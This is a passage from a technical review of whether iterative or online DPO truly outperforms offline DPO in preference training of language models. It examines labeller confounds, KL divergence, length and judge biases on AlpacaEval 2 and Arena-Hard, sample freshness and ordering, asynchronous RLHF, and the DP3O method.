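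Dong and colleagues also ran the recipe with another public reward model, UltraRM-13B, as the labeller. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.7%, compared with 31.3% with the original reward model, and slightly below the 22.5% of offline DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions that also uses a GPT-4 judge, the win rate was 24.3% with UltraRM, 29.1% with the original reward model and 22.4% for offline DPO. The same three rounds therefore helped a lot with the original reward model but hardly at all with UltraRM. UltraRM had learned from several outside datasets, so outside labels don't guarantee a gain.

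The difference in data can be less obvious. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and used a reward model trained on Nectar. Their offline run also used Nectar, but only the top two answers in each ranking, which are probably close in quality. The reward model also had 34 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the policy.

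Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, tested the effects of changing the labeller and changing the answers separately. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models wrote the answers and GPT-4 labelled them. The trained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Relabelling the same answers with PairRM, a small reward model trained on outside preference data, gave 20.8%. When the Mistral model wrote new answers to the same prompts and PairRM ranked them, the win rate was 23.7%. PairRM was the labeller in both of the last two runs, so its outside knowledge cannot by itself explain the 2.9-point difference between them.

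A stronger language model isn't always a better labeller. When Shen and colleagues replaced PairRM with the larger Mixtral-8x7B to judge the policy's new answers, the win rate was 20.5%, about the same as with the original dataset.

### More training and a greater distance

Each round adds gradient steps and newly labelled answers. If the developer also resets the reference model, $T$ rounds act roughly like one round with a penalty of $\beta/T$. In the *RLHF Workflow* recipe, the offline run made one pass over its data, while each iterated round made two. Liu and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ in every round, so the iterated run had more chances to find a good setting than the offline run.

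Such differences can mislead because both methods can over-optimise, so a comparison of two final models can favour either method depending on where each run stopped. Suppose both follow the same curve, with quality equal to $d(1 - 0.1d)$, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. An offline run that stops at a divergence of 4 has a quality of 1.6, and an iterated run that reaches 16 has a quality of 2.4. The iterated run looks 50% better, but the offline run would have done equally well if the developer had let it continue to 16. If either run continued to 64, its quality would fall back to 1.6.

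In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat KL divergence as a budget. They evaluate many checkpoints from each method and compare those at the same divergence. If one method still does better, it has improved the model more for the same amount of change.

Comparing methods at equal compute is more practical, because it shows developers how best to spend a fixed budget. Sampling and scoring answers takes computing time that an offline run could use for a larger model or more training. Runs with equal compute can still differ in KL divergence, and few studies match both.

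| Comparison | Same labels behind both runs? | Distance from the starting model | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | No | Free to differ | More passes for the iterated run |
| Liu and colleagues | Same dataset, but the offline run used only part of it | Free to differ | Extra offline passes tested separately |
| Swamy and colleagues | Yes | Same $\beta$, but distance free to differ | Same number of steps |
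| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Free to differ | Same optimiser settings, but more computing time for the iterated run |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Compared at equal KL divergence | Up to five times as many steps for the offline run |

Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gains in the study by Liu and colleagues. After the first pass over the original pairs, more passes brought no significant improvement, whereas new rounds did. But repeating the same pairs is a weak substitute for adding labelled data, so this result is weak evidence about how well an offline run could do with a larger dataset.

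### How answers grow longer

Even a slight preference for length in the labeller is enough to make answers longer. Dong and colleagues found that the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.06 for their reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM. If reward and length are normally distributed, the best of eight answers scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the worst. It is then longer than the worst by an average of 0.17 standard deviations with their reward model and 0.54 with UltraRM. Training on these pairs with DPO makes the policy wordier, and the next round applies the same selection to its longer answers.

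In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, ordinary iterative DPO reached an average of about 5,600 characters after three rounds, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's answers. Some of the added text was meaningless repetition. To prevent this, they added a length term to the DPO loss. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the winner's and loser's log ratios, the loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

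where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha = 0.02$. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the length term already contributes 2, so the loss is small and the policy has little reason to change. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the term contributes −2. At the start of a round, the push from the shorter winner is about seven times as strong. The policy still learns from long winners, but much less than from short ones.

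| Training | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Raw win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average length in characters | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 13.0% |
| Offline DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | About 2,000 | 22.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 45.5% | 57.6% | About 5,600 | 18.1% |
| Iterative DPO with the length term | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 20.7% |

Without the length term, iterative DPO led offline DPO by 27.2 points in the raw win rate but by 15.9 after the benchmark's correction for length, so on this measure length accounts for about two fifths of the apparent gain. Length doesn't explain the rest, because the version with the length term beat offline DPO by about 20 points with answers of similar length.

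The Arena-Hard results support the sceptical view more strongly, because both iterated models did worse there than offline DPO. The length-regularised model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics questions also fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. A model that had improved in general should not gain 20 points on one set of questions and do worse on the others.

Shen and colleagues also found that repeated rounds amplify the growth in answer length. Some of this growth appears as soon as the policy writes its own answers. With PairRM as the labeller throughout, switching to the policy's own answers raised the raw win rate by 8.8 points but the length-controlled rate by only 2.9, and the trained model's answers became 35% longer. They suspect that DPO is partly responsible. Two answers from the same policy are usually much alike, so a reward model has trouble ranking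 them, and DPO may overreact to small differences. They reduced the problem by making the loss depend on whether the reference model agreed with the reward model's choice.

### How length control works

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

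$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term measures how much better the tested model $m$ is than the baseline $b$. The second measures the effect of length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The third allows for the difficulty of the question, $\gamma_x$. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the questions gives the length-controlled win rate.

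Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are always one unit of $s$ longer, and $\phi$ is 0.8. Its raw win rate is then 65%, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Correcting for length makes a large difference. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Length control narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most places. The win rate of one of them, an iterative DPO model that used PairRM as its labeller and then picked the best of 16 answers, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

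Developers can still influence the corrected score by changing the answer length they request. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a Llama-3-8B model trained to obey length limits had a length-controlled win rate that varied from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length. That six-point difference is about twice the 2.9-point gain from new answers in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

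The correction should also be less reliable for a model whose answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's. The length term then hardly varies from question to question, so the regression can't easily separate a preference for length from a preference for the model. Dubois and colleagues deliberately keep the length coefficient small to stop developers from exploiting the correction, so in unclear cases the regression attributes the preference to the model. This makes the 45.5% for ordinary iterative DPO harder to trust than the 50.5% for the length-regularised version.

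### Other biases in the judge

Length control doesn't correct for other differences in style. Dong and colleagues found that their iterated model's answers had more detail, bullet points and bold text than the offline model's. They considered the clearer structure a key reason for the higher win rate. Human readers may like this formatting too, but it is a much narrower improvement than the benchmark score suggests. The iterated and offline models scored within 1.5 points of each other on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

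Scores also depend on the judge's settings. The iterated model that scored 31.3% reached 37.2% when Dong and colleagues ran the same benchmark in a configuration that they say agrees better with human evaluation.

A judge may also favour models that learned from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, the "students", on each set of answers, then had all three large models judge the results. Their leakage score takes two judges' average win rate for a student and measures how far the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeds it, as a percentage of that average. If the teacher gives its student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, the excess is 10 points, and the score is 20%.

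On AlpacaEval 2, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini was about 18% with both smaller models. For GPT-4o and LLaMA it was close to zero, so the bias depends on which models are compared. The length correction has no term for this bias, so length-corrected results would still include it as if it were quality.

In many iterative recipes, GPT-4 supplied much of the reward model's training data, and a version of GPT-4 then judged the answers on the benchmark. Each round could therefore bring the policy closer to GPT-4's particular preferences. The effect may be weaker than in the experiments by Li and colleagues, because their student models were trained to copy whole answers, while a policy in iterative DPO learns only from judgements of answers. The offline baselines often use GPT-4's labels too, so only the additional bias from further training would widen the gap between them and the iterative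 models.

### The gap that remains with the same labels

Tang and colleagues removed several of these confounds at once. They used a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policy learned directly from the new labels. For the online policy, they used the same labels to train a second preference model with 770 million parameters, the same size as the policy, which judged new answers at every training step. Both policies used the same loss, which is similar to DPO's but aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios.

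At equal KL divergence, the online policy generally had a higher win rate, as judged by the gold model. Its best result was also higher on all four datasets, although the difference was smaller for harmlessness and general chat. The offline method had the advantage of a wider search, because Tang and colleagues varied its learning rate, penalty and training time but used one configuration for the online method. That configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively for summarisation, so the offline method's advantage was smaller on that dataset.

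Neither outside labels nor a greater distance from the starting model can explain this gap. In controlled experiments with the same labels, Swamy and colleagues also found a gap of about 6 points, and Zhang and colleagues found one of about 9. So the confounds can inflate the gains in published recipes, but they don't seem to account for all of them.

Length is harder to rule out as a cause of the gains. A gold model trained on human comparisons may have learned to score answers higher for being long, and the experiment would then count length as part of true quality. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence doesn't make their answers equally long. An answer's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, so a policy that makes small changes across a long answer can have the same total as one that makes larger changes in a short answer.

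### Evidence that would support the sceptic

The most direct test would add the suspected advantages to offline DPO one at a time. For the *RLHF Workflow* recipe, the offline run could learn from all 850,000 pairs used to train the reward model, or from existing answers labelled by the reward model. If outside information is the main cause of the gains, offline DPO should then come close to the iterated model's 31.3%. The relabelling experiment by Shen and colleagues is evidence against this, because PairRM's labels improved the offline result by only 0.4 points. However, PairRM is much smaller than the reward model in *RLHF Workflow*.

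To test whether stronger optimisation explains the gains, researchers could run offline DPO with many values of $\beta$ and many training lengths, then plot quality against KL divergence for both methods. The sceptic would expect the two curves to coincide. Tang and colleagues found that they differ, so the sceptic would have to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that it disappears with larger models or better offline data.

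To control for length and style, blinded raters could compare answers of similar length and format. Researchers could also repeat the gold-model experiments with a gold model whose scores don't depend on length. If the gap then disappeared on several tasks, with the same labels and equal KL divergence, the confounds would be enough to explain it.

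## Experiments that hold the data fixed and change its order and freshness

Tang and colleagues found that online policies still beat offline ones at equal KL divergence and with the same original labels. To find the cause, they changed one feature of the training data at a time, such as the order of the pairs or the quality of the answers. In the most direct test, they trained a policy on every answer and label from an online run, but in random order.

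### How the comparison worked

The gold preference model, its smaller proxy preference model and the policies were all T5 models, a family of language models from Google. Before preference training, the researchers fine-tuned the starting policy on every answer in the four preference datasets, both winners and losers, so it already wrote answers much like those in the pairs. This helps the offline method because its fixed pairs are nearly on-policy when training begins.

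The shared loss came from identity preference optimisation (IPO). If $\Delta$ is the difference between the winner's and loser's log ratios, the loss for each pair is

$$\left(\beta\,\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The loss is lowest at $\Delta = 1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. The online run took 4,000 steps with 32 prompts each, so it learned from about 128,000 newly labelled pairs.

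The researchers measured each policy's quality by its win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge. The opponent had trained online on the gold model's own judgments, so it had better information than any policy in the tests. The prompts came from the training data, so the results don't show how the policies handle new prompts.

### The same data in a different order

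An online run produces a stream of prompts, answers and labels. If a second policy starts from the same weights and trains on that stream in the original order, it should repeat every update. When Tang and colleagues tested this, the training statistics of the two runs agreed to within about 0.1% for most of training, and the final policies were about equally good.

They then shuffled the whole stream and trained on it offline. The shuffled data had the same coverage as the online run and the same labels from the proxy preference model. Yet at a given KL divergence, the policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset. The exception was the general chat data from Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled run came much closer to the online run.

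So on most of the datasets, the remaining difference between the online and shuffled runs is timing. The variety of answers and the number of labels can't explain the online policy's advantage, and the proxy model's better judgment can't explain all of it, because the shuffled run used the same judgments. In an online run, a policy that starts to overuse answer C soon receives pairs that contain C. In a shuffled run, many of those pairs arrive before the policy has begun to write C or long after. The policy in the shuffled run may also drift towards an answer D that the online policy never wrote, and nothing in the data corrects that.

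The test shows only that gradient descent, with a limited number of steps, makes better use of the pairs when they match the current policy. An ideal training procedure that found the lowest loss over all the pairs would reach the same result in any order, so the shuffled data didn't lack information. Shuffling also moves some of the weakest early answers to the end of training, where they might do harm.

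The match doesn't have to be exact. Shuffling the stream slightly left quality at a given KL divergence about the same, and quality fell only when the shuffling was extensive. This is encouraging for iterative DPO, where the answers go slightly stale during each round. However, shuffling also gives a policy some answers from later versions of the online policy, which never happens in ordinary rounds.

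### Training on a stronger policy's answers

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training fails simply because the answers in the dataset are mediocre. They sampled both answers in every pair from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly, even after 20,000 steps.

Theory predicts a much better result. If the data included every possible answer, the best policy under the IPO loss would be

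$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y \succ \mu \mid x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data and $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats one of its answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that wins half the time should gain a factor of $e^5$, about 150, over one that always loses. The researchers suspect that the prediction fails because the strong policy's answers cover only a small part of what the starting policy might write. The pairs compare good answers with one another and contain little about the starting policy's own faults.

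They also tried pairs made from different stages of the online run:

| Source of the two answers | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the starting policy's own answers | Hard to beat |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 steps | About as good as the original dataset, varying by task |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both answers | Worse, with only a slight gain over the starting policy |

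Pairing an 800-step answer with a 4,000-step answer didn't help, even though the two differ clearly in quality. Taking at least one answer from the starting policy did help. These results rule out poor answers and weak contrast as the main reasons for the gap. They don't show that strong answers are useless, because the researchers never paired a starting-policy answer with one from the final policy.

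### Judging well and writing well

The proxy preference models classified their training pairs with 70% to 90% accuracy, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also more accurate on answers from the online run, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. Part of their advantage may come from taking both answers as input together, whereas a policy's implicit reward scores each answer separately.

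This supports the premise of the second explanation, that a separate model judges better than the policy does. But Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately an offline policy classified the original pairs and how good its answers were. The online policies wrote better answers but classified those pairs correctly only around 50% of the time or slightly less. So a developer can't expect to improve a policy's answers just by making its implicit reward more accurate on a fixed dataset.

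In these experiments, no policy, not even the online ones, ranked its own samples significantly better than chance. This suggests a problem for policies that label their own answers. The experiments don't show whether a more accurate labeller would produce a better policy, because the researchers measured the accuracy of the trained policies but did not vary the accuracy of the labeller.

### Other losses and larger policies

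The IPO loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, but it can reduce the probability of both. To test whether this caused the gap, Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that only imitates the winner of each pair. Online training remained better on two datasets, but not on the Chatbot Arena data. So the gap doesn't depend entirely on lowering the probability of losers.

With this loss, however, shuffled online data worked about as well as fresh data. Order may matter less here because imitation always moves the policy towards the answers in the data, whereas lowering the probability of an answer that the policy rarely writes can shift probability to almost any other answer. If so, the shuffling result applies mainly to losses like IPO and DPO.

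The researchers also repeated the tests with larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, but kept the 770-million-parameter preference model. On two of three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed considerably as the policy grew. The gap between the original offline data and online data narrowed more slowly. Larger policies thus seem to depend less on the exact order of the pairs but still benefit from the answers that an online run generates. The larger runs also used smaller batches and fewer steps, which may account for some of the difference.

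### When good answers are unlikely at the start

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples are worth collecting. They varied how often the starting model wrote good answers. They also studied the "negative gradient", the part of a loss that directly lowers the probability of some answers. DPO and PPO have one, but fine-tuning only on winning answers doesn't.

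The first experiments used a toy problem in which each answer was a sequence of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the true reward was known. For a fixed total number of samples, small batches from recent policies worked better than large batches that went stale during training. Staleness did much less harm when the highest rewards went to answers the starting policy was already likely to produce.

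Next, they trained language models to write answers of a certain length. A reward model learned the preference from labelled pairs and then scored new answers, so fresh sampling added no new true labels. To vary freshness, they changed how many answers PPO collected before updating on them 64 at a time. When PPO collected 64 answers, every update used fresh samples. When it collected 256, the last of the four updates used samples that were three updates old.

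| Preferred answers | How often the starting model writes them | Effect of fresher samples on PPO | Offline DPO compared with imitating winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Rarely | Faster and better learning | Much better |
| Close to the average length, 203 tokens | Often | Little difference | About equal |
| As short as possible, with mostly very short answers in the pairs | Rarely | Faster and better learning, with larger gaps in the proxy reward | Much better |

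On-policy DPO, which combines fresh samples with a negative gradient, did better than offline DPO and PPO on both tasks where good answers were rare. All the methods did about equally well on the average-length task. Tajwar and colleagues explain that fresh samples supply answers near the current policy, and the negative gradient then moves probability among them quickly.

The average-length task had little room for improvement, since the starting model was already close to the target. Fresh samples might still help on a task where good answers are common but the model has more to learn. Length is also a much simpler goal than helpfulness, but the researchers found the same benefit from fresh samples with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model of human preferences, using two algorithms other than PPO.

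Reusing samples did less harm than collecting large batches that went stale. PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, probably because it ignores samples whose probability has changed too much. A method that imitates the best of several samples did better with two updates per batch than with one, but many more made the results worse.

### The same number of pairs in more rounds

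Shen and colleagues varied the number of rounds for their 7-billion-parameter Mistral model while keeping the total number of generated pairs constant. Using more rounds, with fewer pairs in each, gave higher peak performance and more stable training. Very small rounds brought little further improvement, so they settled on 20,000 pairs per round.

This is close to the experiment needed to test the averaging explanation, and it shows that the gains don't simply come from labelling more pairs. But adding rounds also weakened the effective KL penalty, because each round's policy became the next reference model. The policy also wrote new prompts in each round, and its answers grew much longer. The researchers credit both the fresh answers and the updated reference model, but their test can't separate the two effects.

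Their measurements show how far ordinary preference data can be from a model's own writing. The Mistral model gave the tokens in UltraFeedback's winning answers an average probability of about 0.32, compared with 0.76 for the winners among its own answers. (These are geometric means calculated from the reported log probabilities.) Offline DPO on such data has to adjust the probabilities of texts that the model would almost never write.

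### How stale the samples may be

Generating answers takes a lot of computing time, so developers want to know how long they can keep using old ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Every $s$ training steps, they updated the model that generated the answers, while offline DPO used only answers from the starting model.

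They ran the comparison on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answers, and on ordinary user requests, where a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses. They also included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The table gives accuracy for mathematics and benchmark scores for user requests, all in per cent.

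| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable in training | Unstable in training |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | Not tested | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
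| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, training on answers up to 100 steps old instead of fresh ones caused no measurable loss in performance. At 64 prompts per step, this means the model generating the answers could be 6,400 prompts behind the model being trained. But offline DPO, which never refreshes its answers, scored about 5 points lower than online DPO on MATH-500, so refreshing the answers at some point did matter.

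The results for user requests are less consistent. On AlpacaEval, $s = 10$ came within 2 points of fully online training, but on Arena-Hard it trailed by 7 points. Training with $s = 100$ was too unstable to use, perhaps because there were only 1,000 prompts. At 32 prompts per step, the policy went through all of them about three times before its answers were refreshed.

Offline and online DPO used the same labeller in each task, so a better labeller can't explain these gaps. But in mathematics, the reference model changed during the online and semi-online runs and stayed fixed in the offline run, so part of the 5-point gap could come from a weaker KL penalty. The comparison on user requests is cleaner because the reference model stayed fixed in every run, but the researchers didn't match the KL divergence of the runs.

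Online DPO on user requests improved the model's answers to them but lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Answers also became longer during training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model scoring longer answers higher. To account for this, they chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward. Even so, the 56-point gain on AlpacaEval probably overstates how much the model improved in general.

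Asynchronous training saves time by letting the model train on stale samples. One group of processors generates new answers while another trains on earlier ones, so neither has to wait. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that online DPO was less affected by old samples than the other RLHF algorithms they tested, and that larger policies were less affected than smaller ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions about 40% faster than with synchronous training, with the same final performance. Further attempts to save computing time reduced performance.

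According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the main difficulties of asynchronous training are keeping it stable and preserving a useful learning signal. Methods such as GRPO can correct for old samples by weighting each answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when samples are very stale, a few answers get enormous weights and dominate the update. This problem is usually measured by the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. If 63 answers have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is only about 5.

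Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and choose a reward baseline that minimises the variance of the update. With these changes, training on mathematics and reasoning tasks remained stable even with samples 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method for reusing old samples matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples.

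These results make strict freshness look unnecessary, at least for tasks with checkable answers. They don't show that developers can stop sampling, because the old answers in asynchronous training still come from recent versions of the policy, whereas an offline preference dataset may come from entirely different models. The number of steps is also a poor measure of staleness by itself. In the length experiments by Tajwar and his co-authors, PPO did worse with samples only three updates old, presumably because the policy changed quickly between updates.

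### When other models' answers work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found cases where a model learned more from other models' answers than from its own. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO. In each round, the training pairs came either from UltraFeedback, where several other models wrote the answers, or from the model's own samples. PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

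| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Other models' answers | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Other models' answers | Other models' answers | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Other models' answers | Own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own answers | Other models' answers | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
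| Own answers | Own answers | 44.5% | About 19% | 5.6% |

Llama did best with its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from other models' answers in the first round, but after that round its own answers were far more useful. Phi-2 never clearly benefited from its own answers. At Phi-2's low win rates, the sampling error on 805 questions can be as large as 0.8 points, so most of its small differences could be due to chance.

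Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs diverse answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality answers close to the best answers it can write itself. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences, so it would start in the later stage. Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning and would reach that stage after one round.

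This agrees with the theory of passive exploration, in which a model can't learn from good answers that it never samples. It seems to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh samples help most when good answers are unlikely. But their fixed pairs generally didn't come from much stronger models, and their on-policy runs sampled again many times, so the policy could gradually move towards rare answers. Zephyr had only two rounds, and the UltraFeedback answers included good writing that it rarely produced itself.

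This result is also in tension with the strong-policy test on T5 models, where better answers barely helped. The sources of the pairs may explain the difference. Both answers in that test came from one strong policy, while UltraFeedback mixes answers from strong and weak models, so some of its losing answers may resemble what a weak policy writes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes combining the two kinds of data by generating one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixing it with an existing dataset, which avoids labeling answers during training.

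### Which explanations the results favour

Together, the experiments suggest that models learn more from pairs close to their current outputs. Shuffled data with the same answers and labels usually did worse than fresh data, and offline DPO trailed even when the same labeller judged the starting model's own answers. But answers from a fairly recent version of the policy often work just as well, and a weak model may first need answers from another source.

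The evidence supports only a weaker form of the second explanation. Separate preference models judged better than policies, but their labels were not enough when the answers arrived in the wrong order. A good judge seems to help most when it scores answers that the policy is likely to write. Averaging over batches also can't explain the advantage of fresh data in the shuffling test, since both runs used the same labels with the same errors. However, that test kept the reference model fixed, so it doesn't show whether averaging helps when the reference model changes between rounds.

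The evidence for strict freshness comes mostly from small models and may not apply to larger ones. Order mattered less for T5 policies as they grew, and old samples hurt larger policies less in asynchronous training. Tajwar and colleagues also found that DPO lowered the probability of preferred answers in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on pairs of similar answers, but raised it in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. They attribute this to the larger model's greater capacity and to clearer differences between the answers in each pair. The gap between online and offline DPO was still large at 8 billion parameters, so for models of that size, refreshing the answers occasionally seems more important than keeping every sample up to date.

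## Experiments that change the quality of the reward model

The experiments on order and freshness changed which answers the policy learned from, but not the quality of the labeller. If most of the gain comes from a separate reward model, a policy that labels its own answers should improve much less, and offline training on the reward model's scores should recover much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested both predictions, then corrupted the original labels to see how well repeated rounds work with a poor reward model.

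### One set of labels, with and without a reward model

Zhang and colleagues used single-turn conversations from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters on the human preferences and used it to relabel the pairs, drawing each winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The final dataset had about 4,700 prompts for training and 2,500 for testing. The policies were Pythia models, first fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

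Offline DPO made one pass over the relabelled pairs. For iterative DPO, the researchers fitted an explicit reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned network, and kept it fixed. Each of the three rounds used a third of the prompts, with eight answers per prompt. After three rounds, the two policies had trained on the same number of prompts.

The explicit reward model matched the gold model's probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was more accurate at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new answers. But it was trained with ten times the policy's learning rate and batches twice as large, so some of its advantage may come from those settings.

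### Learning offline from the reward model's probabilities

To find out whether a policy could benefit from the reward model without writing new answers, Zhang and colleagues developed Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O). It trains on the original pairs but replaces each label with a probability. Let $\hat p$ be the reward model's probability that the labelled winner is better, and $p_\theta$ the probability implied by the policy's implicit reward. The loss for each pair is

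$$-\big[q \log p_\theta + (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta)\big], \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha = 0$ the policy learns only from the reward model. Each training step changes the policy in proportion to $q - p_\theta$, and $p_\theta$ starts at 0.5. Suppose $\alpha = 0$. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a 60% chance, the first update is a fifth as strong as DPO's, and training stops changing the policy once it also implies 60%, whereas DPO would keep raising it towards 100%. If the reward model gives the labelled winner only a 20% chance, the policy moves towards the other answer, so the reward model's estimate can override a label that looks like a mistake.

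Probabilities have the advantage of varying less than labels. When one answer is better with a probability of 70%, a single label still records a clear win for one side, and it's the wrong side 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on the true probabilities gives a loss with lower variance. A learned reward model only estimates these probabilities, and any error in its estimates biases the policy, so whether DP3O helps depends on how accurate the reward model is.

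The table shows the results for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The average win rate is the mean of the two win rates beside it.

| Training | Win rate against the SFT model | Win rate against the dataset's preferred answers | Average win rate | Gain in gold reward | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
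| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | 41.2% | 0.16 | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | 61.8% | 1.20 | |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

DP3O recovers about half of the 9.4-point gap in average win rate and about a third of the gap in gold reward, so it clearly falls short of iterative DPO, although Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable. It recovers 71% of the gap against the SFT model and 40% against the dataset's preferred answers, which are harder to beat.

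Softer labels aren't enough by themselves. Two older variants of DPO assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong, which the researchers set at 30% to match their data. They scored 54.7% and 58.3%, below ordinary DPO. The benefit seems to come from distinguishing reliable labels from unreliable ones.

The researchers also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, with 17.6% compared to 15.1% for Mistral-7B and 19.3% compared to 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. They took the baseline results from earlier work, so small differences in set-up could account for some of these gains.

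### Separating the judge from the fresh answers

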